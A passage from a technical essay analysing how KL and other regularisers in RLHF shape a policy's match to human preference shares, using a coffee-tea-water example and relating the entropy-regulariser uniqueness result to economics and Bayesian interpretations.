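The KL penalty prevents the complete collapse that comes from maximising reward alone. Whether it leaves minorities with a meaningful share depends on β and the reference model.

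### Early stopping

Developers usually stop training before it reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues infer from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that the company used early stopping. They accept that early stopping can reduce the bias somewhat but argue that it can't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the wrong distribution.

The drinks example suggests that early stopping can help or hurt, depending on β. Consider an idealised training method called mirror ascent, which changes the log probabilities directly. If it starts at the reference model, it passes only through policies of the form

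π_ref(y|x) exp(s r(x,y)) / Σ π_ref(y′|x) exp(s r(x,y′))

where s rises from 0 towards 1/β. Stopping at a given s therefore produces the same policy as training to the end with a larger weight, 1/s.

At β = 0.1, s rises from 0 to 10. Stopping at s = 2.8 would give 67% coffee, 33% tea and 0.2% water, which is much closer to the target than the end point. At β = 1, s never exceeds 1. Every earlier policy lies between the reference model and the optimum, and coffee's share stays below 35%, so stopping early makes the result worse.

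So early stopping can limit the over-sharpening that a small β causes, but it doesn't remove the influence of the reference model. No stopping point gives all three drinks their correct shares. Real training methods follow less regular paths than mirror ascent, and one of those paths might pass closer to the target by luck, but the developer would still need a way to tell when to stop.

### Can β correct a badly scaled reward?

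So far the reward model has been perfect, which made any β other than 1 a source of error. Real reward models can overfit their training data and exaggerate how strongly people prefer one response to another. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β can then be useful as a correction. Dividing the whole objective by β does not change its optimum, and gives

E[r(x,y)/β] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If the learned rewards are all twice as large as they should be, setting β = 2 restores the right scale. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat r/β as the reward in their experiments, so their target, the softmax of r/β, also changes with β.

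This is a good reason not to insist on β = 1 for every reward model. But the correction only works if the reward model's scale is off by the same factor everywhere. A reward model may overestimate the strength of preferences about poems and underestimate it for politics, and a single β cannot correct both. Developers would also have to choose β by comparing the reward model's predicted percentages with people's actual choices. They usually choose it to limit the exploitation of errors in the reward model, and there is no reason to expect a β chosen that way to correct the scale as well.

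Even when β corrects perfectly for the scale of the learned rewards, the optimum still depends on the reference model. For example, if the learned rewards for the drinks were doubled and β were 2, the optimum would again be 35% coffee, 62% tea and 3% water.

### Replacing KL with another divergence

The KL divergence is only one way to measure the distance between the policy and the reference model. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) considers a whole family, the f-divergences, as penalties that might strike a better balance between reward and diversity. Each member of the family comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

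D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and f(u) = ½(u − 1)² gives the χ² divergence.

If the reference model is not uniform, none of these penalties can match the softmax target for every reward function. Suppose people like all the responses equally. The target is then uniform, but every policy has the same expected reward, so the best policy is the one that minimises the penalty, which is the reference model itself. The same argument applies to any other measure of distance that is smallest when the two distributions are equal.

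This leaves the possibility that another divergence would work with a uniform reference model. To check, we need the optimum for a general f. We maximise the expected reward minus β D_f(π ‖ π_ref), and use a Lagrange multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x,y) − β f′(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − λ = 0

where f′ is the derivative of f. If f is strictly convex, f′ is increasing and has an inverse, so

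π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (f′)⁻¹((r(x,y) − λ)/β)

The multiplier λ depends on the prompt and is chosen so that the right-hand side sums to 1. For the usual KL penalty, f′(u) = log u + 1, and its inverse is an exponential, so λ contributes only a common factor, exp(−λ/β), which becomes part of 1/Z(x). For other divergences, λ stays inside the inverse of f′ and affects the ratios between response probabilities.

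The first version of Xiao and colleagues' paper, from May 2024, omits λ from this formula, which makes the result depend on the arbitrary constant in the rewards. For example, with the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), the inverse function is −1/v. Shifting the drinks' rewards so that water's is 0 leaves people's preferences unchanged, but makes the formula without λ divide by zero. The paper is still correct that other divergences do not give a match.

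#### The KL divergence in the opposite direction

For KL(π_ref ‖ π), the formula becomes

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y))

where λ is larger than every reward. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that exactly one such λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, provided the reference model can produce a response with the highest reward. For the drinks at β = 1, λ is about 0.013, and the optimum is 38% coffee, 58% tea and 4% water. This is slightly closer to the target than the usual KL optimum, but tea still comes first.

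People often describe this divergence as "mass covering", because a simple distribution fitted with it tends to spread over all the peaks of a complicated one. The usual KL divergence has the opposite reputation, for concentrating on a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these descriptions can mislead when the divergence is a penalty on a flexible policy. Its direction then determines the formula for the optimum, and β and the sizes of the rewards largely determine how concentrated that optimum is. At β = 0.1 the new penalty gives 90% coffee, 10% tea and 0.6% water. This is less extreme than 99.7% coffee but still far from the target. (What happens to diversity in trained language models is a separate, experimental question.)

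KL(π_ref ‖ π) also complicates Xiao and colleagues' claim that preference collapse persists under every f-divergence. Suppose we add a fourth drink, juice, whose reward of 0.5 makes it the most popular of the four. The softmax target gives it 62%. If the reference model never suggests juice, the usual KL optimum never does either. But KL(π_ref ‖ π) doesn't penalise responses that the reference model never produces, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can include them if their rewards are high enough. With this penalty and β = 1, juice gets about 36%.

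That exception applies only to the most popular response. For any response with a lower reward, the probability is less than β π_ref(y|x) divided by the gap between its reward and the highest reward, so it goes to zero as the reference probability does. The trained model would still almost never suggest an unpopular drink that the reference model hardly ever suggests. So under this penalty the claim holds for minority preferences, but it can fail for a majority's favourite.

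#### The χ² divergence

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study χ² penalties for a different purpose: stopping the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. They show that the usual KL penalty can be too weak for this. The χ² divergence grows much faster than KL as the policy moves away from the reference model.

A serious drawback of the χ² divergence for matching is that its optimum can give zero probability to responses that the reference model does produce, as Huang and colleagues note. Its derivative, f′(u) = u − 1, is finite at u = 0, so nothing prevents the optimum from reaching zero. When the general formula produces a negative number for a response, the true optimum gives that response no probability. In the drinks example at β = 1, the optimum is 33% coffee, 67% tea and no water, although people and the reference model both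 choose water 10% of the time.

Huang and colleagues avoid these zeros by adding the usual KL penalty to the χ² penalty. The combined penalty has f′(u) = u + log u, which goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so every response the reference model can produce keeps a positive probability. It also limits how far the policy can amplify a response, which helps protect against a faulty reward model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio of the optimum to the reference model grows at most roughly in proportion to 1 + R/β, whereas under the KL penalty alone it can grow like exp(R/β). But the optimum is still the reference probability times a function of the reward, even though that function is no longer exponential.

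The next table compares the penalties at β = 1. The last column replaces the tea-heavy reference model with a uniform one.

| Penalty | Optimum with the tea-heavy reference (coffee, tea, water) | Optimum with a uniform reference (coffee, tea, water) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 35%, 62%, 3% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 38%, 58%, 4% | 59%, 27%, 14% |
| χ² | 33%, 67%, 0% | 61%, 38%, 1% |

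Of the three penalties, only the usual KL penalty matches the target when the reference model is uniform. With the other two, coffee's share is nearly right, but tea's and water's are inaccurate.

#### Why only one f-divergence works

The first-order condition explains why no other choice of f would do better. Suppose some f-divergence with weight β gives the softmax target for every reward function. Any positive probabilities p(y) that add up to 1 could be the target, since the rewards could be log p(y). Putting r = log p and π = p into the condition gives

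log p(y) − β f′(p(y) / π_ref(y|x)) = λ

The left-hand side must therefore be the same for coffee, tea and water. If we move some of the target's probability from water to coffee and leave tea's unchanged, tea's left-hand side stays the same, so λ does too. Coffee's left-hand side must then also stay the same, even though coffee's probability has changed. This is possible for every such change only if β f′(u) equals log u plus a constant.

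Integrating shows that β f(u) is u log u plus a multiple of u − 1. That multiple contributes nothing to the penalty because the probabilities add up to 1, so the penalty must be the usual KL divergence with an effective weight of one. Substituting this back into the condition requires log π_ref(y|x) to be the same for every response, so the reference model must be uniform.

(The argument needs at least three responses. With only two, any change to one probability also changes the other, and some other functions f give a match.)

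When the reference model is uniform over k responses, the KL divergence equals log k − H(π). Subtracting it from the expected reward gives the same optimum as adding the Shannon entropy H(π), so the only f-divergence penalty that matches every reward function is the entropy regulariser in another form.

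## Which regularisers match the reward model's preferences

Every f-divergence penalty compares the policy with a reference model, but a regulariser can instead depend only on the policy's own probabilities. Xiao and colleagues prove that, among all such regularisers, Shannon entropy with a weight of exactly one is still the only one that matches every reward function, up to added terms that don't affect the optimum.

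### The condition at the optimum

Take a prompt with k possible responses, and write π_i for the policy's probability of response i and r_i for its reward. The regulariser adds R(π_i) to the reward of each response, where R is a smooth function that we have yet to find. The objective is

Σ π_i [r_i + R(π_i)]

Choosing R(π) = −log π adds the policy's entropy to the objective. Choosing R(π) = −π subtracts Σ π_i², the chance that two independently drawn responses are identical.

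If we increase π_i slightly, the objective changes at the rate r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i). The last term appears because a change in a response's probability also changes the bonus for producing it. The probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase for one response has to come from another. At an optimum where every response has a positive probability, no such transfer can raise the objective. The rate must therefore be the same for every response:

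r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = λ

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which can depend on the prompt and the rewards but not on i.

We now require the optimum to be the softmax target. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives r_i = log π_i + log Σ exp(r_j). The sum is the same for every response, so we can move it to the right-hand side and combine it with λ:

log π_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = μ

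In the drinks example, coffee's reward is 0.69 higher than tea's. A policy that suggests coffee 60% of the time and tea 30% will shift further towards coffee unless something offsets this difference. So R + πR′, the extra bonus from a small increase in probability, has to be 0.69 lower at 0.6 than at 0.3.

### Solving for the regulariser

The left-hand side of the condition depends only on π_i, so we can write it as h(π_i). Xiao and colleagues then differentiate it, treating μ as a constant. But μ could change with the target, so the proof needs one more step.

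For any two probabilities a and b with a + b less than 1, some reward function gives one response the target probability a and another b, with the rest going to the remaining responses. For that reward function, the condition gives h(a) = h(b). If a + b is 1 or more, we can compare each with a small enough third probability s to get h(a) = h(s) = h(b). So h is constant between 0 and 1.

Its derivative is therefore zero, which gives

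πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

Xiao and colleagues call this the *preference matching differential equation*. It is easy to solve because πR″ + 2R′ is the second derivative of πR. The equation then becomes

(πR)″ = −1/π

Integrating once gives (πR)′ = −log π + A, where A is a constant. Integrating again gives πR = −π log π + π + Aπ + C₂. We then divide by π and write C₁ for 1 + A:

R(π) = −log π + C₁(x) + C₂(x)/π

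The derivation treats one prompt at a time, so the two constants can differ between prompts. No other smooth function can match the target for every reward function. We still have to show that these functions do match it, because the condition only rules out policies that a small transfer would improve.

### Why the entropy regulariser works

Start with R(π) = −log π, and write p_i for the softmax target. Replacing r_i with log p_i + log Σ exp(r_j) turns the objective into

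Σ π_i [r_i − log π_i] = −Σ π_i log(π_i / p_i) + log Σ exp(r_j)

The first term on the right is −KL(π ‖ p), and the second doesn't depend on the policy, so the target p is the only optimum. Under the KL penalty, the same calculation gave an optimum that also depended on the reference model's probabilities.

For the drinks, the three strengths add up to 1, so the last term is log 1 = 0. Each policy's score is then minus its KL divergence to people's shares:

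| Policy | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's shares | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| KL-penalty optimum at β = 1 | −0.99 | 0.77 | −0.22 |
| Each drink a third of the time | −1.34 | 1.10 | −0.24 |
| Tea-heavy reference model | −1.18 | 0.80 | −0.37 |
| Always coffee | −0.51 | 0.00 | −0.51 |

Always suggesting coffee has the highest average reward and the uniform policy has the highest entropy. People's shares have the highest total.

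This proof assumes a fully flexible policy and perfect training, so it doesn't guarantee that a real language model trained with this bonus will write readable text. Xiao and colleagues found that their model's text was often unreadable.

### What the two constants do

C₁ adds the same amount to every response's score, so its expected value is C₁ under any policy and it can't affect the optimum. Xiao and colleagues use it to subtract the average reward. A separate average for each prompt would take a lot of compute, so they subtract a single average over all prompts.

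The C₂ term looks more consequential, because C₂/π gives a large bonus to rare responses if C₂ is positive. But the policy produces those responses rarely, and the two effects cancel:

Σ π_i × C₂/π_i = kC₂

With C₂ = 0.1, suggesting water 10% of the time earns a bonus of 1 each time, while suggesting it 1% of the time earns a bonus of 10 each time. Both contribute 0.1 to the average.

The cancellation fails if a probability is exactly zero, because a response the policy never produces never receives its bonus. The sum is then C₂ times the number of responses the policy can produce. If C₂ is negative, the policy can raise its score by dropping responses completely. At C₂ = −1, matching people's shares scores 0 − 3 = −3, while always suggesting coffee scores −0.51 − 1 = −1.51. The theorem therefore holds only if the policy keeps every probability above zero or the sum also counts C₂ for responses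 the policy never produces. A language model normally meets the first condition.

Apart from this boundary case, the whole family amounts to the Shannon entropy plus a constant.

### Letting the regulariser differ between responses

So far R has been the same function for every response to a prompt. The KL penalty doesn't have this form, since it penalises responses more heavily when the reference model rarely produces them. Xiao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for regularisers R_i that can differ between responses.

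The condition at the optimum is the same, except that the function h now also depends on the response. For every pair of different responses i and j, and all probabilities a and b with a + b less than 1,

h_i(a) = h_j(b)

If we hold b at a small value and vary a, the right-hand side doesn't change. So h_i is constant, and it equals the same constant for every response. Integrating as before gives

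R(π) = −log π + C₁(x) + C₂(x,y)/π

C₁ comes from the constant that all responses share, so it can't depend on y. C₂ can depend on y because it comes from the second integration, which we do separately for each response.

C₁ can't vary between responses, because adding C₁(x,y) to the score is the same as changing the reward. For example, a bonus of log 2 for tea doubles its strength, so the optimum becomes 46% coffee, 46% tea and 8% water.

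The theorem also confirms the earlier result for the KL penalty, which has R(π) = −β log π + β log π_ref(y|x). This fits the formula only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform.

The expected value of the C₂ term is Σ C₂(x,y), which doesn't depend on the policy. A developer could choose a different C₂(x,y) for every response, but this would change the exact objective by at most a constant, so there is no need to tune it. Xiao and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose nonzero values that would work well in practice, and leave the question for future research. One possibility they mention is C₂(x,y) = C π′(y|x), where π′ is a language model with fixed parameters and C is a number. For this proposal, the sum is C.

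### How C₂ can change the result by accident

The C₂ term can still do harm if a developer handles it incorrectly in training. RLHF can't add up the objective over every possible response, so it uses a policy gradient method, such as proximal policy optimisation, which samples some responses and estimates from them how to change the model's parameters.

Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and suppose that each response has a fixed score s(x,y). Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient of the expected score is

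∇ Σ π(y|x) s(x,y) = E[s(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)]

The algorithm can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over sampled responses. It raises or lowers each sampled response's log probability in proportion to that response's score.

If the score itself depends on the parameters, the full gradient has a second part, E[∇s(x,y)]. With the entropy regulariser, s includes −log π, and the second part is

−E[∇log π(y|x)] = −Σ ∇π(y|x) = 0

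because the probabilities always add up to 1. So a developer can compute −log π for each sampled response, add it to the reward as if it were a fixed number, and still get the right update on average.

The same shortcut fails for C₂/π. Its full gradient for a sampled response is

(C₂/π) ∇log π − (C₂/π) ∇log π = 0

The two parts cancel for each sample separately, so the term doesn't even change the random variation in the estimate. But if the developer treats C₂/π as a fixed reward, only the first part remains. On average it contributes

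Σ C₂(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), summed over every response

This is the gradient of Σ C₂(x,y) log π(y|x), which does depend on the policy. The training run would then maximise a different objective:

−KL(π ‖ p) + Σ C₂(x,y) log π(y|x)

Suppose the developer follows the proposal above, with C = 1 and the tea-heavy reference model as π′. The added term then equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. It pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and the optimum becomes about 40% coffee, 50% tea and 10% water. Setting C₂ = 0.1 for every drink instead pulls the policy towards equal shares, and the optimum is 54% coffee, 31% tea and 15% water.

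For real text, the added rewards would also be enormous. A response of 100 tokens with an average per-token probability of 0.5 has 1/π ≈ 10³⁰, so even C₂ = 0.001 would add about 10²⁷ to its reward. Xiao and colleagues set C₂ to zero in their experiments, which avoids these problems.

### The regulariser has to work for every reward function

The uniqueness proof depends on choosing the regulariser before we know the rewards. If a developer already knows how people's choices are split, many other regularisers match that split.

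Suppose people choose coffee 60% of the time, and tea and water 20% each. The regulariser R(π) = −1.37π subtracts 1.37 Σ π_i² from the expected reward. At the optimum, r_i − 2.75π_i must be the same for every drink. Coffee's reward is higher than the other two by log 3, or 1.10, which equals 2.75 × (0.6 − 0.2). The optimum is therefore 60–20–20, even though the regulariser contains no logarithm.

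The match disappears when people's choices change. With the original shares of 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% water, the same penalty produces 63% coffee, 37% tea and no water.

Developers use one regulariser for thousands of prompts, and people disagree more about some than others. It is therefore reasonable to require a match for every reward function, although this is somewhat stronger than necessary in practice. If a reward model's scores always stay within a fixed range, some target probabilities never occur, and the proof does not constrain R at those values. With text, nearly every complete response has a tiny probability, so the value of R at a probability of 0.9 hardly matters.

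The regulariser could also depend on the rewards themselves. For example, it could cancel the original reward and penalise the squared difference between the policy and the target. This would match the target for every reward function, but the developer would first have to compute the target probabilities, which requires a sum over all possible responses. The entropy regulariser requires only the probability that the policy gave to the response it just produced, which Xiao and colleagues point out makes it much easier to implement.

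### Two responses and a more general proof

The argument that h is constant used a third response to absorb the remaining probability. If only two responses are possible, their probabilities are a and 1 − a, and the condition only requires h(a) = h(1 − a). Any h that is symmetric around one half will do. For example, h(π) = π(1 − π) leads to

R(π) = −log π + 1 + π/2 − π²/3

This regulariser matches the target for every reward function on two responses, although it isn't in the family that Xiao and colleagues derived. With three drinks it only approximates the target, giving 61.4% coffee, 29.9% tea and 8.7% water.

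The exception matters less than it first appears to. Adding up the extra terms for two responses gives

Σ π_i (1 + π_i/2 − π_i²/3) = 7/6

for any probabilities that add up to 1. So the total bonus is again the entropy plus a constant, and only the way of dividing it between the two responses is new.

This suggests a more general result about the total bonus, Ω(π). The bonus can be any function of the whole distribution, not necessarily a sum of separate terms for each response. Suppose the softmax target maximises E[r] + Ω(π) for every reward function, and let V be the maximum value.

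If we raise the reward of one response by a small amount ε, V rises by at least ε times that response's old probability, because we could keep the old policy. It rises by at most ε times the new probability, because the new policy was already available before the change. The two probabilities become equal as ε shrinks, so the derivative of V with respect to the reward is the response's softmax probability. The function log Σ exp(r_j) has exactly the same derivatives. V must therefore equal log Σ exp(r_j) + C for some constant C. Subtracting the target's expected reward from V leaves its bonus:

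Ω(p) = log Σ exp(r_j) + C − Σ p_i r_i = −Σ p_i log p_i + C

Every distribution with positive probabilities is the softmax target for some reward function, so Ω must equal the Shannon entropy plus a constant on all of them. This holds for two or more responses, even if R is not smooth. It also rules out more complicated bonuses, such as the square root of the entropy.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

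Adding an entropy bonus is not a new idea. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which researchers developed before RLHF for language models, maximises

E[r(x,y)] + α H(π)

The developer chooses the weight α, which must be positive. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x,y)/α), just as it would under a KL penalty with β = α and a uniform reference model. The policy matches people's shares only when α = 1. At α = 2, for example, it suggests coffee 47% of the time, tea 33% and water 19%.

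Xiao and colleagues say that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning differs in purpose from matching the reward model's preferences. Developers who use it tune α to get good performance, whereas matching leaves nothing to tune.

Whether α is free or fixed depends on whether the rewards have a definite scale. In a typical reinforcement learning problem, such as teaching a robot to walk, the designer chooses the reward. Giving 10 points for each metre instead of 1 describes the same task, so α has no natural value. A reward model fitted to comparisons does have a definite scale, because differences in reward reflect how divided people are in those comparisons.

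A weight of one is correct only for rewards on that scale. Chess ratings use essentially the same formula, but a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a reward model's scores were on the chess scale, the matching weight would be 400/log 10, or about 174. A developer who divides all the rewards by their standard deviation before reinforcement learning must divide the weight by the same number. Otherwise the policy will no longer match the human preferences the reward model learned.

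#### Entropy of responses and entropy of tokens

A second difference, specific to text, is that the regulariser in the theorem is the entropy of complete responses. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so this entropy is the expected sum of the next-token entropies over the response. To maximise it, training has to reward an early token for the variety it makes possible later.

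A simpler entropy bonus leaves this out. It spreads out the next-token distribution at each prefix the model reaches, but gives earlier tokens no credit for later entropy. The two versions can have very different optima.

In the earlier example, one sentence suggests coffee, with a strength of 0.6, and nine suggest tea, each with a strength of 0.4. Here we assume the first token decides between coffee and tea. With the full entropy bonus, tea gets a probability of 86% because choosing it leaves nine sentences to vary between. With the simpler bonus, the first token's probabilities depend only on the rewards, log 0.6 and log 0.4, so tea gets 40%.

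Here the simpler bonus happens to give the split between drinks that people want, even though it isn't preference matching. But this depends on the wording. If the nine tea sentences all began with different tokens, each would compete with coffee at the first step, and tea would get 86% again.

### Earlier results in economics

Economists studied the same optimisation problem long before RLHF, to explain why people don't always choose the option they value most. They call the softmax formula *multinomial logit*.

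In *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, Mattsson and Weibull (2002) consider a person who must make an effort to carry out any choice reliably. The person maximises the value of the outcome minus the disutility of the effort. Mattsson and Weibull identify a particular disutility function from a set of axioms, and the logit formula follows from it as a special case.

In their model, adding alternatives doesn't inflate the value that the person achieves, but with a plain entropy bonus it would. With that bonus, three equally good drinks with rewards of 0 give a maximum of log 3, or 1.10, and adding a fourth equally good drink raises it to 1.39. Setting C₁ = −log k removes this effect without changing the optimum.

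Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, come even closer to the uniqueness result. They study people who choose probabilities p(z) for the items z on a menu to maximise

Σ [u(z) p(z) − c(p(z))]

where u is the person's utility and c is a strictly convex cost. The cost function c corresponds to −πR(π) in the notation for regularisers.

They start from observed choices and ask which utilities and costs could have produced them. If the choices vary enough across menus of up to three items, the cost function is unique apart from rescaling it together with the utilities and adding terms of the form γp + δ. It follows that people choose by the logit formula only if

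c(p) = αp log p + γp + δ

Dividing by p and reversing the sign gives −α log p − γ − δ/p. Xiao and colleagues derived the same formula nine years later, with −γ as C₁ and −δ as C₂, except that the weight α is free here because utilities inferred from choices have no fixed scale. As Fudenberg and colleagues explain, utility and cost are in the same units, so rescaling one means rescaling the other by the same factor.

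They point out that if the cost can depend on both the item and the menu, assuming an additive cost places no restriction on the choices. Xiao and colleagues allow the same kind of dependence in their second theorem, on the response and the prompt, but still find that only the entropy matches the reward model's preferences. The results differ because a preference-matching regulariser in RLHF has to work for all possible rewards, while an economist has only one set of utilities to explain.

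With other cost functions, the ratio of two items' choice probabilities can depend on how many other items are available. One such function that Fudenberg and colleagues discuss is −η log p, with η > 0, which is equivalent to a KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalty with a uniform reference model. Suppose that η = 1, one item has a utility of 1, and all the others have a utility of 0. With one alternative, the person chooses the better item 1.62 times as often as the other, but with ten alternatives, only 1.10 times as often as any one of them. Under the logit formula, the ratio would be 2.72 in both cases.

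#### Why would anyone choose at random?

In RLHF, the usual interpretation of a 60–40 split is that different people want different things. The economic models instead describe a single person who chooses at random. This may be because choosing reliably takes effort or attention, or the person may randomise on purpose. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which subjects were offered the same choice between lotteries several times in a row, after being told that the questions would repeat. A large majority did not always pick the same option.

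If annotators behave the same way, asking them the same question twice would not cleanly separate sincere minorities from mistakes, because some changes of answer would be deliberate. The reward model could fit the comparisons equally well whether the randomness came from differences between people or from within each person. The case for reproducing the randomness is weaker if it comes from within each person.

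Deliberate randomisation can make sense for someone who is unsure what their own utilities are. Fudenberg and colleagues show that their objective is equivalent to a game against an opponent who can change the utilities at a cost. Xiao and colleagues give a similar interpretation of the entropy regulariser. The objective E[r] + H(π) equals the smallest value, over all altered rewards r′, of

E[r′] + log Σ exp(r_j − r′_j)

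The second term is the penalty for altering the rewards. For a policy with positive probabilities, the worst choice of r′ is r − log π, up to a constant. If the policy is the softmax target, this makes all the altered rewards equal, so favouring any response would not raise the expected altered reward. Someone who distrusts the reward model could therefore use the same regulariser to guard against errors in its rewards, even if they did not care about matching people's preferences. But they would have no particular reason to set its weight to one.

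A related theory, rational inattention, assumes that people maximise their expected payoff minus a penalty for the information they use about their options. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) measures this penalty by the Shannon information that a person's choices carry about the payoffs. It sets the penalty's weight to one without loss of generality because the distribution of the payoffs is unspecified. The resulting choices follow a logit formula that adds to each option's payoff the logarithm of how often the person chooses that option overall. These overall frequencies enter the formula in the same way as the reference model's probabilities do under a KL penalty with β = 1, but they come from the person's own choices, while the reference model in RLHF stays fixed.

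## Reaching another target by changing the penalty or the reward

The entropy regulariser with a weight of one leads to the softmax target, but a developer may want a different distribution, such as the results of a survey in another country or a version of the softmax target that doesn't count every paraphrase of an opinion separately. A small change to the objective makes either target possible.

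### One extra term in the reward

Suppose we add a function s(x,y), which stays fixed during training, to the reward and give the entropy bonus a weight of α:

maximise E[r(x,y) + s(x,y)] + α H(π)

This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the reward r + s, so the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ exp((r(x,y) + s(x,y))/α)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The optimum equals a target q, with positive probability for every response, if (r + s)/α is log q plus a constant. This gives

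s(x,y) = α log q(y|x) − r(x,y) + c(x)

where c(x) is any number that is the same for all responses to the prompt. Suppose that in another country 30% of people choose coffee, 50% tea and 20% water. With α = 1 and the original rewards, s is −0.69 for coffee, 0.51 for tea and 0.69 for water, and the optimum is 30–50–20.

The formula works for any such q, but the −r in it cancels the reward model, so the human comparisons no longer affect the result. A developer who can already draw samples from q could skip reinforcement learning and simply fine-tune the model on those samples. It is more useful to let q supply part of the target and the reward supply the rest:

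π(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α)

Now s is α log q. The function q assigns weights that don't have to add up to 1. If α = 1, for instance, giving each of the nine tea sentences from the earlier example a weight of 1/9 has the same effect as subtracting log 9 from its reward.

### The regularisers that match the new target

Xiao and colleagues proved which regularisers match the softmax target for every reward function. A change of variable extends their result to the new target. Let r̃ = r/α + log q, so that the new target is the softmax of r̃. Dividing the objective by α turns it into

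Σ π(y|x) [r̃(x,y) + R(π(y|x))/α − log q(y|x)]

where R can differ between responses. Since r can be any reward function, so can r̃. The theorem then requires R/α − log q to be −log π plus the two terms that don't affect the optimum. Multiplying by α, and absorbing it into the constants, gives

R(π) = −α log π + α log q(y|x) + C₁(x) + C₂(x,y)/π

The KL penalty belongs to this class, with q = π_ref and α = β. It therefore has an exact matching property of its own: for every reward function, its optimum is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). (Soft Preference Learning, a method from Slocum and colleagues, gives the entropy and cross-entropy parts of the penalty separate weights α and β, which amounts to choosing q = π_ref^(β/α).)

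The drinks result of 35% coffee, 62% tea and 3% water is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective at β = 1. Whether this is a bias depends on whether the reweighted reference model is a reasonable target.

### Is the reference model a prior?

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence, which makes the KL optimum a Bayesian posterior.

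Their derivation takes β = 1 and assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. For example, r could be the log probability that a text is inoffensive. By Bayes' rule, the reference model's inoffensive texts then have the distribution π_ref exp(r)/Z, where Z is the probability that a text from the reference model is inoffensive. This distribution is the KL optimum. The RLHF objective is a lower bound on log Z, and statisticians call maximising such a bound *variational inference*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes RLHF in these terms.

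The drinks example fits this reading too. Suppose the tea-heavy model makes 100 suggestions, and each is shown to a randomly drawn person who accepts it only if it is their favourite drink. On average, people accept 12 of the 20 coffee suggestions, 21 of the 70 tea suggestions and 1 of the 10 water suggestions. Of the 34 accepted, 35% are coffee, 62% tea and 3% water. At β = 0.1, a suggestion is accepted only if ten randomly drawn people all accept it, which is why coffee then gets 99.7%.

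Korbak and colleagues argue that this view helps developers find what went wrong, because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. They add that it handles strict rules well. If a chatbot must never curse, the target can be the reference model restricted to texts without curse words, which keep their relative probabilities. They also note that maximising reward without a divergence makes models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without maximising a reward work well, and conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF.

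Commenters on a blog version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* disagreed about how principled the penalty is. One called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and said developers who want ten different answers should include diversity in the reward. Another replied that people may never be able to give good feedback on some complex tasks, in which case staying close to existing data limits the damage from optimising bad feedback. The second commenter added that a conditional version of the original distribution is exactly what one wants for a model meant to predict the world.

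For matching people's preferences, there is a more specific objection: the frequencies of a language model's texts are not a prior over opinions. A prior about people's taste in drinks would be a set of beliefs about the shares themselves. Suppose a statistician starts with the reference model's 20–70–10, gives it the weight of 100 survey respondents, and then surveys 1,000 people who split 60–30–10. The new estimate is

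(20 + 600)/1,100 ≈ 56% coffee, 34% tea and 10% water

With 10,000 people, it is within half a percentage point of the true shares. The initial guess matters less as the evidence grows.

More data doesn't reduce the reference model's influence on the KL optimum. Even if developers fitted the reward model to a million comparisons, the optimum at β = 1 would still be 35–62–3. Lowering β doesn't help either, because it corresponds to asking more people to accept the same suggestion, not to surveying more people. I therefore think the Bayesian reading is mathematically correct, but it describes what the reference model would suggest given that someone accepts the suggestion, rather than estimating what people want.

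The reference model still knows something useful, namely how people normally phrase things. We can keep this and discard its opinions by choosing

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(o|x)

where π_ref(o|x) is the total probability of all responses that express the same opinion as y. If people care only about the drink and not the wording, this choice with α = 1 gives 60% coffee and 40% tea, however many tea sentences there are. A developer could estimate the totals by sampling a few hundred responses from the reference model and sorting them by opinion. Nonsense expresses no opinion, so it would need a weight of zero or a very low reward.

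The Bayesian result also assumes that training reaches the optimum of an objective with an explicit KL penalty. Developers sometimes stop training at a chosen KL divergence instead, or rely on proximal policy optimisation to limit each update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the exact result holds in these cases. The result holds for the idealised mirror ascent described earlier, but it is not guaranteed in real training.

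### Keeping the penalty and correcting the reward

A developer with working RLHF code may prefer to leave the KL penalty alone and change the reward. With a new reward r′, the optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(r′/β). It equals q if

r′(x,y) = β [log q(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

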